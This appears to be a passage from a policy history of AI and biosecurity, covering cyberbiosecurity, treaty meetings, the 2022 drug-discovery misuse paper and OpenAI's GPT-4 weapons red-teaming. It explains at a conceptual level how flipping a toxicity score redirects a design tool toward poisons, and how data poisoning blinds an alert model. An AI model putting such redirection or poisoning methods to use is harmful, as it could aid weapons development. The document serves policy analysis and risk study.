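Much of the remaining attention to AI came through cyberbiosecurity, which deals with attacks on the computers, data and automated equipment that biology now depends on. The field grew out of the same concerns about theft and corrupted data that were raised at the FBI's workshops. Early papers in the field did not necessarily mention AI. The abstract of *Converging and emerging threats to health security*, from November 2017, refers to "data science" and "advanced computing", and its example of a computer attack is ransomware that cripples a hospital.

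Bajema described how sabotage might work in a company that engineers yeast to make chemicals. The company keeps its gene sequences on a network and uses its own algorithms to improve them. A competitor who broke into the network could alter the sequences or the software, and the company would at least have to stop research and production until it had found and corrected the fault. The attacker could do this damage without designing a pathogen, and would need computer skills but hardly any skill in biology.

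AI entered this literature both as a tool that attackers might use to break into systems or exploit what they stole, and as a new target, because software that learns from data can learn the wrong thing. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) defines data poisoning as introducing training data that causes a learning system to make mistakes. For example, a health agency might train a program on past hospital records to raise an alarm when an unusual illness appears. If someone had added false reports of that illness to the records over several months, the program would learn to treat it as normal and might fail to raise an alarm when real cases appeared.

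Pauwels helped bring this argument into treaty discussions. The weak points listed in her slides for a meeting of BWC experts, *Cyber-AI-Bio Convergence*, include automated laboratories, patient data stored in the cloud and the software patients use to manage their care. In May 2021 Hybrid CoE (2021), a European centre in Helsinki that studies hostile acts short of war, made a similar case. It cited a phishing campaign that IBM had uncovered in December 2020 against organisations that helped keep COVID-19 vaccines cold during delivery. It argued that such attacks could cause deaths and also damage public trust in the institutions that handle biological information.

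The vaccine phishing campaign was a real event, while no one at the time could point to a real case of an AI-designed weapon. But phishing is an old method, and the report of the campaign was not evidence about AI. Work on cyberbiosecurity made it normal to mention AI and biosecurity together, but the threats it described were largely theft, fraud and sabotage. Its remedies were mostly ordinary computer security measures and, like those discussed at the FBI's workshops, did nothing about biological research that was already published.

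### The AI researchers had a different list

Specialists in AI were meanwhile writing their own account of how people might misuse it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had 26 authors from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI. It grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017 that brought together experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Brundage and colleagues did not list biology among those fields or among the three areas into which they divided the threats: digital, physical and political security.

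The report's general argument would have applied well to biology. AI systems can do work that used to require human labour and expertise, so more people can carry out a given attack, more often and against more targets. One heading covers giving low-skilled people abilities that once took high skill, which is close to biosecurity specialists' main worry, but the example under it is a long-range rifle that aims itself. The other physical threats in the opening scenarios involve drones, vehicles and robots, such as a cleaning robot that carries a bomb into a ministry.

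The report treats chatbots as a tool for deception. Brundage and colleagues expected criminals to use convincing chatbots to win people's trust in long conversations and then trick them. They limited their forecasts to technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. That period ran to early 2023, so it included OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

The two groups of researchers overlapped. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017), published three months before the Malicious Use report, surveyed what might matter next in that field. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge was an author of both works, and both included researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Researchers at these institutions, which were set up to think about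 catastrophes, could therefore have considered AI and biology together. The two groups seem to have worked separately mainly because their subjects differed. The organizers of a meeting about AI misuse invited experts on drones and hacking because AI already had obvious uses for an attacker in those areas.

Another of the 26 authors was Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, whose later warnings about AI and biology CNAS examined in 2024.

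### The system nobody described

Biosecurity writers in these years imagined AI as a tool for specialists that would search genetic data, improve a design, run a laboratory robot or guide a drone. They did not describe a single general system that members of the public could ask about almost anything in ordinary language, and that would explain its answers at whatever level they needed.

Brockmann and colleagues wrote in *Bio Plus X* that only access to AI experts and data limited an actor who wanted to make advances in AI. That was a sensible description of someone building a system. It doesn't apply to someone using a chatbot, who needs only an internet connection and perhaps a subscription, because the company that made the chatbot has already hired the experts and gathered the data.

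Bajema came closest with her idea of stored expertise, but a file or a video holds only what an expert put into it, so it cannot suggest what went wrong when a beginner's experiment fails. A chatbot can at least try, and the beginner can describe the result, ask again and try something else. CNAS was concerned about this ability in 2024.

The first reports understandably did not foresee ChatGPT. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues observed that AI did best at tasks that didn't require common sense or a broad understanding of the world, and SIPRI said much the same a year later. The language software of the time gave little reason to think otherwise. But the omission affected who received the recommendations. The biosecurity reports addressed treaty members, governments, universities and the biotechnology industry. They made few recommendations to the companies that would build general AI systems,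 such as testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge before releasing it.

Their forecasts about specialised tools have proved more accurate. Dunlap and Pauwels expected machine learning to help manage the complexity of engineered organisms, and biological design tools now do roughly that. The emphasis on tacit knowledge has also lasted. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), based on a meeting of experts in June 2025, still treats tacit knowledge as a complication in measuring how much AI helps. SIPRI's strongest reason for calm had been that most terrorist groups lacked expertise and would have trouble finding it. General chatbots were a possible new source of that expertise, so researchers would have to test SIPRI's assumption.

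## Why did treaty meetings and governments do little before 2022?

In July 2019, members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) heard a talk on AI in Geneva and discussed it for part of a morning. The chairman wrote up the discussion in a summary with no official status. Members had discussed gene editing much more fully the year before and took no action on that either. Any explanation has to cover both why AI got little attention and why even the subjects that got plenty of attention rarely led to a decision.

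### How science reached the agenda

The Biological Weapons Convention requires members to consider new science when they review how the treaty is working. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for a scientific advisory board to help with this. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) points out that under the biological treaty the work depends on whichever governments choose to do it.

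Review conferences are also years apart. According to CBW Events' *MX1 on cooperation and assistance* (2021), nobody had discovered the gene-editing method CRISPR when members met in 2011, but many laboratories around the world were using it by the next conference in 2016.

Members tried to fill the gap with annual Meetings of Experts. The 2016 review conference could not agree on a programme for them and left the decision to a meeting the following year, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP), a non-governmental network that publishes daily reports from Geneva. The 2017 meeting settled on eight days of expert talks a year from 2018 to 2020, two of them for science, and fixed the subjects. The mandate, reprinted in the United Nations' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts on review of developments* (2019), lists risk assessment, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists,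 and genome editing as the special topic for 2018. It calls for particular attention to the "positive implications" of new science. AI had no item of its own and could be discussed only as a general development or under "any other" developments.

Within a session, a subject came up if a government submitted a paper or gave a presentation on it, or if the chairman invited an outside expert. The treaty's support unit had three staff and no science officer, so it could not push a neglected subject forward. Any conclusion needed consensus, first among the experts and again at the annual meeting of member states, so one government could block it. At the end of 2018, the annual meeting recorded only that "no consensus was reached on possible outcomes", according to the *Report on the 2019 Meetings of Experts of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2019) by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament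 programme of a women's peace organisation.

### A session on gene editing

The August 2018 science session kept closely to its special topic, gene editing, which was the subject of papers from the United States, Britain and Iran. Gigi Gronvall, who had spoken at the FBI's workshop in 2015, presented the American paper. Its aim, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Senior scholar Gigi Gronvall, PhD, presents emerging biotechnologies paper*, was to identify advances that should concern the treaty's members and suggest ways to reduce the risks. Michael Imperiale presented the National Academies' study of synthetic biology, which he had chaired and which included a short discussion of AI. But BWPP's *MX2* (2018) doesn't include AI among the developments it picks out from the discussion. It lists gene editing, gene drives (which spread a genetic change through a wild population),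 better DNA sequencing and the re-engineering of cells to make new products.

The head of the UN's Geneva office opened the session by reminding delegates of the disarmament agenda that Secretary-General António Guterres had launched in May. The agenda's passage on lowered barriers to biological weapons named synthetic biology and gene editing, which the experts had come to discuss. Its highest disarmament priority, however, was the total elimination of nuclear weapons (United Nations, 2019). UN News' *Terrorists potentially target millions in makeshift biological weapons 'laboratories', UN forum hears* had a similar emphasis to the session, leading with gene editing and do-it-yourself biology.

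Afterwards the session's chairman, Pedro Luiz Dalcero of Brazil, suggested that members concentrate on risk assessment and the code of conduct. According to SIPRI, he thought these offered "the best prospect for an agreed outcome" at the next review conference. This was sensible advice for a body that works by consensus, but it also favoured subjects that governments had discussed for years, since a non-binding code is easier to accept than a position on a technology few delegates had studied.

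### AI gets part of a morning

The next science session opened on 31 July 2019. The chair, Yury Nikolaichik of Belarus, moved the item on "any other" developments to the front so that delegates would hear the newest information first. BWPP's *MX2* (2019) notes that the change caused some controversy, although a student who attended wrote in The Trench's *Experiences of a student at the Meetings of Experts* that most delegations didn't mind. As a result of the change, Eleonore Pauwels gave the meeting's first talk, on the convergence of AI, computer security and biotechnology, and a detailed round of questions followed.

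The chairman's summary has one passage on the subject. Members discussed what this convergence might mean for health, medicine, industry and agriculture, and noted its benefits and the risk of misuse. They asked for closer collaboration among experts and for tools for the overlap between computer security and biosecurity. They said that all members should share in the benefits and that nobody should restrict the exchange of knowledge and equipment. Reaching Critical Will adds that participants thought the international community still understood these threats poorly.

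These requests came from the cyberbiosecurity side of the debate. The summary contains no request to test AI systems or limit what they can do. None of the session's seven working papers has AI in its title. The three invited experts came from the Wilson Center, the National Academies and Johns Hopkins, rather than from companies or laboratories that built AI. Delegates could have read about biology and AI in a dedicated section of *Bio Plus X*, which Brockmann and colleagues had published that March.

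### The committee that almost everyone wanted to discuss

A standing scientific committee might have studied AI between meetings, and governments had proposed one in various forms since at least 2011. That year, India asked for a structured review of new science, and Australia, Japan and New Zealand asked for an annual one. Switzerland proposed a dedicated body in 2013. By 2019, according to the United Nations report, members broadly supported considering such a process and agreed on many of its features, such as independence from politics and experts from a wide range of regions.

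On the last day of the 2019 session, one member proposed that the report recommend setting up a scientific advisory committee. The report does not name the member, but it was probably Russia, which had held a breakfast event called "Scientific Advisory Committee" two days earlier. Some delegations objected on procedural grounds and others disliked the wording. Several would have accepted a more neutral sentence in favour of reviewing science. In the end the meeting asked the chairman to mention the proposal in his own summary, which was not binding.

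Part of the disagreement was over design. A small, selected panel could study a new subject quickly, but it would probably need central funding, and countries without a seat might distrust it. A group open to experts from every member would be more inclusive but slower, and each government would pay for its own experts. By 2021 many members were moving towards a hybrid of the two.

Some governments had broader objections. Iran opposed a science committee in 2019, arguing that the treaty has a different structure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Cuba doubted that one was practical. An older dispute about access to technology lay behind these objections. *Experts Face BWC Tensions, Developments* (Mackby, 2019) describes developed countries warning about bioterrorism while developing countries complained that they did not get the full benefits of biotechnology. Iran and the non-aligned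 countries wanted a committee on cooperation to promote sharing biology for peaceful purposes, which Britain and others opposed. In 2021 Iran raised the possibility of adopting the two committees together. A government that cared mainly about access had little reason to agree to a science committee alone, because it could trade its consent.

The old argument over inspections made a deal even harder. Russia, Iran, Brazil and others wanted to resume negotiations on a legally binding protocol, while the United States and Britain wanted smaller practical steps. American delegates warned in 2019 that the convention risked becoming irrelevant.

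### The pandemic year

COVID-19 then delayed the 2020 meetings by a year. The support unit and the chairs held 90-minute webinars in the autumn, but these had no formal status, according to SIPRI. When the experts met in Geneva in September 2021, they spent nearly nine hours on science. CBW Events describes long discussions of the rival committee designs, laboratory safety standards, codes of conduct, and research that had helped against COVID-19. India gave a presentation on converging technologies, but the account does not mention AI by name.

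The European Union's 2021 statement, *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC)*, does not mention AI either. In it, the EU supported Germany's proposal for a board of scientists and asked for a permanent science role in the support unit. It also argued that the pandemic had shown how vulnerable the world was to disease, and that the treaty had to remain relevant as biology changed.

### A UN survey finds room for machine learning

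*Advances in Science and Technology in the Life Sciences* (Warmbrod, Revill and Connell, 2020), published in August 2020 by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, was the most substantial treatment of AI from the UN's disarmament bodies in these years. It looked at three groups of technologies over the coming decade: tools for reading, writing and editing DNA; nanotechnology; and the combination of big data, machine learning and AI. It also considered how each might affect immunology, neuroscience, reproduction, agriculture and infectious disease.

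Their section on AI begins with the falling cost of sequencing a human genome, from more than $10 million in 2003 to about $1,000 when they wrote. Biologists therefore had far more genetic data than anyone could examine by hand, and machine learning could find patterns in it. This helped defenders too, because investigators were already using such software to look for signs that someone had engineered a microbe.

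Warmbrod and colleagues described several dangers. Automation reduces human oversight, so a biased or manipulated algorithm might lead to a dangerous product before anyone noticed. Analyzing genetic and clinical records together might help someone design the targeted weapons that earlier reports had discussed. They also saw "profound implications" in applying machine learning to protein engineering, because it could help identify toxins and other active molecules that someone could use to cause harm.

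The point about proteins comes closest to the later concern about biological design tools, but it takes up only one sentence. The report gives four pages to genetic technologies and less than two to AI. Its table of possible consequences shows how unsettled the subject was. Under AI, the table lists "mind control" for neuroscience and, for agriculture, drones that monitor pests and labour. Diplomats would have struggled to tell from the report which possibility deserved a meeting.

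Warmbrod and colleagues were more concrete about genetics than about AI. They could point to a published experiment in which scientists had rebuilt an extinct relative of smallpox from ordered DNA, and to companies that already screened such orders. There was no equivalent experiment to cite for AI, and no existing safeguard to extend. They also thought significant biological weapons would still require considerable resources and expertise. They recommended that members study new technologies in more depth at future treaty meetings, including the review conference then due in late 2021.

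The treaty's scope also helps to explain the lack of urgency. It prohibits biological weapons according to their purpose, so it already covers any agent that someone might design with AI, and members did not need to amend the ban. But they lacked a way to judge whether the technology made violations more likely and whether their national laws still worked.

### The Swiss meetings

Switzerland had meanwhile created a forum that was better at this kind of work, the Spiez CONVERGENCE conference, which has met roughly every two years since 2014. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, runs it with the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, with support from the Swiss foreign and defence ministries. The speakers come from universities and from companies ranging from start-ups to multinationals, and arms control officials take part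 in the discussions. The organisers choose topics and speakers based on whether the research could affect the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, so a subject can be discussed without government sponsorship or consensus.

The first Spiez CONVERGENCE conference was about chemists making biological molecules and biologists making chemicals. By the third, in 2018, AI was on the programme, under bioinformatics and big data. In *Spiez CONVERGENCE 2018*, a set of slides for diplomats at that year's chemical weapons review conference, Mogl and Schmidt (2018) explained that machine learning had become better at prediction but needed large data sets and a lot of computing power. Their example was software that predicts how well a chemical reaction will work and suggests structures with improved properties. The slide ends with the statement that "reliable safeguards need to be found and implemented",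 but does not suggest any.

One of the 24 slides covered AI. But the organisers returned to the same subjects from one conference to the next, so they could see how fast each was moving and drop those that turned out not to matter much. Mogl and Schmidt reported that since 2014 the discussion had shifted from materials and equipment to information, automation and remote manufacturing. They also thought that the need for tacit knowledge still held back non-state groups. Their assessment was more useful than what the treaty's own meetings produced, and it came from people who had questioned the scientists directly.

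The conference has no authority over the treaty. Switzerland presented the results of the 2018 meeting to BWC delegates at a breakfast event in 2019, but the delegates had no obligation to act on them. The conference influenced the AI debate mainly by inviting a drug-discovery company to speak at its 2021 meeting. The invitation led the company to run an experiment, which it published in 2022.

### A warning in Washington

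In the United States, the most prominent official warning came from AI specialists. Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that AI might help someone engineer a pathogen to be more lethal or to target people with a particular genetic profile. It wanted the government to treat biotechnology as a national security priority and to update its biodefence strategy to account for such threats.

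The report was several hundred pages long, and most of it concerned competition with China, military uses of AI, computer chips and the shortage of skilled staff. The passage on pathogens covered one threat among many, and it was a forecast not based on any experiment. SIPRI and the National Academies had already been somewhat sceptical of one idea in it, genetically targeted weapons.

After the AI commission made its recommendations, Congress set up a separate commission on emerging biotechnology in December 2021, and the Biden administration published a new biodefence strategy in October 2022. Neither created a rule for AI developers, and COVID-19 had given the government strong reasons to revise its biodefence plans whatever the AI commission recommended. The AI commission probably made it easier for later officials to raise the subject, but it is hard to find a decision before 2023 that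 depended on its advice about biology.

### Which explanations hold up

Treaty deadlock explains the lack of decisions well, but it explains much less well why AI got so little attention. The same divided membership, under the same rules, gave gene editing a special session with papers from several governments. A government could have submitted a paper on AI too, since consensus is needed only for the meeting to agree on a conclusion.

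The pandemic is an even weaker explanation, because AI was already a minor subject in 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic began. It did prevent a year of formal treaty meetings and fill the next session with other concerns, and it must have taken up the time of many biosecurity officials.

The separation between AI experts and biosecurity experts mattered more. At the treaty meetings, biosecurity researchers described AI to diplomats, and no AI developers attended as invited guests to answer questions. In Washington, AI experts wrote only briefly about biology. The separation was not complete. From 2014, the Spiez meetings brought industry scientists and arms control officials together, but AI was still only a small part of the 2018 programme.

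The lack of a demonstration seems to me the best explanation for the lack of attention. Laboratories used gene editing every day, and scientists had published experiments that worried other scientists. For AI, delegates had only predictions, which ranged from better protein design to mind control. Waiting for stronger evidence was defensible in 2019, but having no body that could look for it was less so, because members had to wait for someone outside the treaty to produce it. Even a demonstration would probably have done little more than put AI on the agenda, judging by what members did about gene editing.

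### The 2022 review conference

The delayed review conference opened in Geneva on 28 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT two days later, while delegates were still making their opening statements. They had prepared for years to discuss an advisory committee, cooperation and verification, and they negotiated over those subjects for the next three weeks.

Members reached a modest agreement to set up the working group that is now due to make recommendations to the 2027 conference. The group was open to all members and could meet for up to fifteen days a year. Its task was to develop one mechanism to review science and another to promote cooperation, a pairing similar to one Iran had raised in 2021. Members also added one person to the support unit's staff. The group had to work by consensus, so any government could still hold up the science mechanism until it was satisfied with the rest of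 the group's work. But members now had a regular place to discuss AI. InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) describes an exercise in Trieste in February 2024 in which scientists simulated a meeting, on AI, of the advisory body that the treaty still lacked.

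## What did the 2022 drug-discovery paper change?

In March 2022 the journal Nature Machine Intelligence published "Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery", by Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins. In their experiment, software built to find medicines generated about 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in under six hours. Until then, people who worried about AI and weapon design had relied mostly on predictions. The experiment concerned chemical weapons, and nobody made any of the molecules, but the paper became a standard example in arguments about AI and biology.

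### An invitation to Switzerland

Ekins runs Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina that uses AI to look for drugs, often for rare diseases that larger companies neglect. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the organisers of Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss arms control conference, asked in 2020 for a talk on how someone might misuse the company's technology. The staff worked on computers and had never considered this, because they associated security risks with laboratories that handled pathogens or toxic chemicals.

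Ekins said in Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022) that he came up with his idea quickly because time was running out. The company's program, MegaSyn, normally steered away from toxic molecules, and he suggested steering towards them instead. Urbina, a scientist at the company, made a few small changes to the code, started the program and went home. He opened the results around noon the next day.

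### How the search works

Programs of this type work in a loop. A generator proposes molecules, and separate models trained on measurements of known substances predict how each molecule would act in the body and score it. The generator then produces more molecules like those that scored well. In drug discovery, a predicted useful effect raises the score and predicted toxicity lowers it.

Suppose the score is predicted usefulness minus predicted toxicity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In an invented example, a molecule with a usefulness of 0.8 and a toxicity of 0.1 scores 0.7, while another with a usefulness of 0.7 and a toxicity of 0.9 scores −0.2, so the search favours the first. If a programmer adds toxicity instead of subtracting it, the scores become 0.9 and 1.6, and the search favours the second. This change requires no new information about toxicity, because a model that predicts toxicity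 well enough to avoid poisons can also be used to find them.

The team also directed the search towards substances resembling a well-known nerve agent, without entering its exact structure. The results included that agent and other known chemical weapons, although none of them were in the training data. They also included many new molecules that the models predicted would be even more toxic. The 40,000 figure counts molecules that passed a threshold the team chose, so a stricter threshold would have produced a smaller number.

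### What the experiment left out

The team did not make or test any of the molecules. It did not check whether a chemist could make them, and it did not use the separate software that plans how to do so. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer drug research, notes that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a program and how many candidates it would then produce, but not that any particular candidate was toxic.

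The predictions also call for caution because the new molecules were quite unlike those used to train the toxicity model, and such models tend to be less reliable on unfamiliar material. A search that keeps the highest-scoring molecules will also keep some whose toxicity the model has overestimated. The known weapons among the results are good evidence that the search was finding dangerous molecules, though their presence is less surprising given that the team had aimed the search at such molecules. We cannot infer from them how many of the unknown molecules would be as toxic as predicted.

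The hazard was also chemical. A poison harms the people exposed to it, while some pathogens can spread from person to person, and the experiment did not involve infection or transmission. The team wrote that their approach would work equally well for some larger molecules, including peptides (short chains of the units that make up proteins), but they had not tested this. Some natural toxins are peptides, and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) covers toxins, so the boundary between chemical and biological weapons is not sharp. The paper went furthest beyond its evidence in calling it "entirely feasible" for a machine to create a deadly chemical weapon without a human. That would require making and testing a substance, and the experiment had covered only design.

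### The critics and the replies

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, thought the paper too alarmist. She compared the molecules, which Radiolab had called "recipes" in its title, to lists of ingredients for very elaborate cakes that only an outstanding chef could work out how to bake. Scientists who tried to make existing chemicals more harmful had often failed, she said, and making a substance that exists only on a computer would be harder still. She told Scientific American that new rules could be premature until someone showed that the technology readily led to weapons.

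Chris von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, agreed that people could misuse these tools but said that specialists in computational drug design had long known that a program for reducing toxicity could be made to increase it. He considered a real attack with an AI-designed chemical very unlikely because the models could not reliably judge whether a chemical was feasible to produce, a weapon needs properties besides toxicity, and existing agents are already lethal enough for anyone willing to use them. He feared that alarming headlines would lead to rules that hampered drug research without stopping a determined state.

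A reply in the same journal, Blum's "No chemical killer AI (yet)", also pointed out that known agents were an easier option than new ones. Brackmann and colleagues repeated this point in their September 2022 account of the Spiez conferences, and wrote that the experiment needed to be seen in a wider context. Invernizzi, one of the original paper's four authors, also co-wrote that account, so at least one of the four accepted part of the criticism.

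Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* compares an attacker's task with drug development. Drug companies have strong incentives to turn AI designs into products, yet they still face problems with stability, raw materials and manufacturing. An attacker would face many of the same problems, which is a good reason to doubt that an amateur could use the list of candidate molecules. The comparison is less reassuring about a government with skilled chemists, because a long list might save them time.

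In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Ekins replied that the team had stopped on purpose. He wrote that finding known weapons among the results was validation enough, and that the aim was to make other companies think about misuse. The critics were right that evidence was missing, but supplying it would have required making possible nerve agents. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that the team was right to go no further. The team also published a formal reply, *A teachable moment for dual-use*, in July 2022.

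Ekins later seemed less certain about the exercise. In his slides for a talk titled *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, he credited publication with increasing discussion of misuse and then asked, "should it have even happened?"

The chemical weapons treaty's own experts have since moved closer to the 2022 paper's view of the design step. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, warns that people with limited training in chemistry could increasingly use prediction tools to identify toxic substances. It also predicts that automated laboratories will reduce the need for tacit knowledge, although these are still most common in advanced research. If that need falls, the critics' main objection will weaken.

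### From a journal to the White House

Science rejected the paper, and Nature Machine Intelligence took five months to publish it. Editors and reviewers removed details beyond those the authors had already withheld. The journal then released the paper early by mistake, and the authors found out when blogs picked it up. The Economist, the Financial Times, the Washington Post and many other outlets went on to cover it. Ekins thought the timing had helped, because the paper appeared the month after Russia, a country known for using chemical weapons, invaded Ukraine.

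Officials responded quickly. In March, staff from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council asked for a briefing by video call. During the call they also asked for the list of molecules, but Ekins refused. He told Radiolab that he had also refused other scientists, because chemists with the list might look for the molecules that were easiest to make.

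In June he spoke in Paris to the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. According to Ekins, he also received invitations from the OPCW and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and a phone call from the FBI. These contacts show who was interested in the small company's three-page commentary, but not what they did afterwards. The OPCW says its interest in AI began well before the paper. It held its June 2022 workshop on AI in chemistry to carry out a 2018 recommendation from its scientific advisers.

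The paper's proposals were aimed at people who build AI. They included a code of conduct for companies, ethics training for computing students, a hotline for reporting misuse, and controlled access to powerful models. The paper cited OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-3, a predecessor of the language model behind ChatGPT, as an example. Biosecurity reports from 2017 to 2021 had contained few recommendations for AI developers, so this was a real change, although every measure was voluntary.

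### How a chemical result entered the biology debate

The paper and its coverage mixed the terms for chemical and biological weapons from the start. The paper's summary referred to "biochemical weapons", as did the title of King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) correctly used "chemical" in its headline, but its text said the algorithms could "easily be inverted to develop bioweapons". A later podcast, Lux Capital's *AI, bioweapons and the future of warfare*, said the debate about AI and bioweapons "got started" with the paper. The debate is at least eight years older, since the FBI-funded report on big data discussed the design of biological weapons in 2014.

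Carelessness is part of the explanation, but many government offices also deal with both chemical and biological weapons, and the Spiez conference considers the treaties on them together. AI companies also grouped these risks when they began testing for them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes, under a single heading, tests of whether the model could help with nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. An official responsible for all four had good reason to keep the drug-discovery paper for reference.

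The paper also gave the biological debate an example it had lacked, which a speaker could explain in two sentences and which came with a memorable number. The principle carries over to biology, because many biological design tools also search for molecules with desired properties, and someone could change what they search for. The analogy is weaker on data, because the company's model had plenty to learn from in toxicity measurements for thousands of chemicals. Researchers have far less data on what makes a pathogen spread or cause severe disease, so a similar search in biology might work much less well. The paper is therefore a reasonable illustration of how someone might redirect a design tool, but poor evidence about how dangerous the results would be in biology. It also provides no evidence about chatbots, because the experiment didn't use them.

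Policy documents seldom made these distinctions. A partial exception was *Charting a Responsible Future in AI and Biosecurity* (2023), a webinar briefing packet in which the National Academies' Forum on Microbial Threats reprinted the paper in November 2023 and listed it under chemical design. In July 2023, Senators Edward Markey and Ted Budd had introduced two bills on AI and public health. The announcement from Markey's office, *Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI* (2023), cited growing warnings about chemical and biological weapons but did not name the paper. One of the bills had "biosecurity" in its title and also covered chemical weapons, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*). That bill never became law.

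The senators reintroduced the other bill in February 2025, and this time the press release, *Markey, Budd Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (2025), did cite the experiment. It misdated the study to 2019 instead of 2022. It also cited an exercise in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had questioned chatbots about pandemic viruses, and presented the two papers together as suggesting that AI could help develop chemical and biological weapons. But the experiment involved a specialist program and poisons, so it didn't support the claim about biological weapons, and the exercise with general chatbots and viruses didn't support the one about chemical weapons.

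### Before and after

The paper had many of the qualities of a focusing event, something sudden and vivid that draws policymakers' attention to a problem. It was surprising and easy to understand, and it reached the White House within weeks. But nobody was hurt, and there was no culprit to pursue or failed agency to reform, so an official who found it alarming had no obvious next step.

The documents from the surrounding years suggest that the 2022 paper had a limited effect. O'Brien and Nelson's risk framework, the UN survey by Warmbrod and colleagues, the US AI commission's warning and Hybrid CoE's paper all appeared in the two years before March 2022. Lentzos herself had written in December 2020 about technology that might allow biological weapons aimed at particular groups, as Hendrix notes in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*. All of these were about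 biology or health, and none reported an experiment like the 2022 paper's.

Over the following year, much of the new writing was about chemistry and came from people connected with the paper or responding to it. This included Blum's criticism, the authors' reply, the Spiez organisers' account and, in February 2023, a second article by the same four authors on preventing AI from creating chemical threats. That month the OPCW's scientific advisers recommended closely monitoring AI-assisted chemistry. This small sample doesn't show a wave of biosecurity reports prompted by the paper, though a fuller search might change that picture.

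Activity on the biological side came later. InterAcademy Partnership (2024) refers to a virtual meeting on AI and the Biological Weapons Convention in November 2023, twenty months after the drug-discovery paper. Computer-only research has since entered American policy on dual-use biology. The government's May 2024 policy discussed it to a limited extent, according to *Virologist Opinions*, a study based on interviews with virologists. The drug-discovery paper was a well-known example of such research by then, but that does not show that it influenced the policy.

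The paper gave officials a concrete case and introduced the subject to companies that had never considered it. It is much harder to credit the paper with the surge of attention in 2023. If the experiment had been enough to make governments act, the bills and biosecurity meetings should have started in 2022, while officials were calling Ekins. Most came after the release of ChatGPT that November, when people could try the AI system that worried them.

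## Which warnings reached policymakers in 2023?

In August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to look for dangers in a more capable model, GPT-4. It published their findings in March 2023. Over the next seven months, warnings came from a former weapons inspector, a meeting of specialists in Italy, researchers at MIT and Oxford, the head of an AI company and a non-profit organisation. Several of them had questioned chatbots about biological weapons, which the forecasters of 2017 to 2021 could not do. But their tests were small, and some of the most influential results stayed private.

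### OpenAI tests its own model

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the model, describes work by more than 50 outside experts in fields from economics to biological risk. They red-teamed the model, which means they acted as adversaries to find its weaknesses. Some checked whether GPT-4 could give useful information to people seeking nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. They had access to an early version with few safeguards and to later ones.

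The testers researched a set of questions using both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. They finished sooner with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, without losing accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to gather public but obscure information and explain it to a non-expert. It expected people without formal scientific training to benefit most.

OpenAI also reported that many of GPT-4's answers were too vague to use, impractical or wrong. Longer answers contained more errors, and the testers could not get the model to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI did not think that access to GPT-4 would be enough to make a weapon, because anyone trying would still need materials and equipment.

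OpenAI was right to compare the model with search engines, and several later warnings included no such comparison. But OpenAI did not report the number of questions or give separate results for the four kinds of weapon, so we cannot tell how much time the model saved on biology. Faster research is also limited uplift, because it does not give a beginner practical skills.

Experts who commented at the time were mostly calm. Gaulkin (2023) interviewed several of them for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI...*. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations had spent about ten hours testing GPT-4, mostly in a version without safeguards. "I didn't think it was that scary," she said, though she had looked at disinformation, hacking and military systems, not biology. John Burden, a Cambridge researcher, doubted that research was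 the biggest obstacle for someone who wanted a weapon of mass destruction. He worried more that a model without safeguards might become public, because people could then retrain it on specialist data.

Burden also told Gaulkin that he had not seen a developer write about the weapons risks of an actual system in this way before. OpenAI did not address the system card to any government, but the card may have mattered for policy mainly because officials could now cite a company's own account of what its product might do.

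### A black box at the White House

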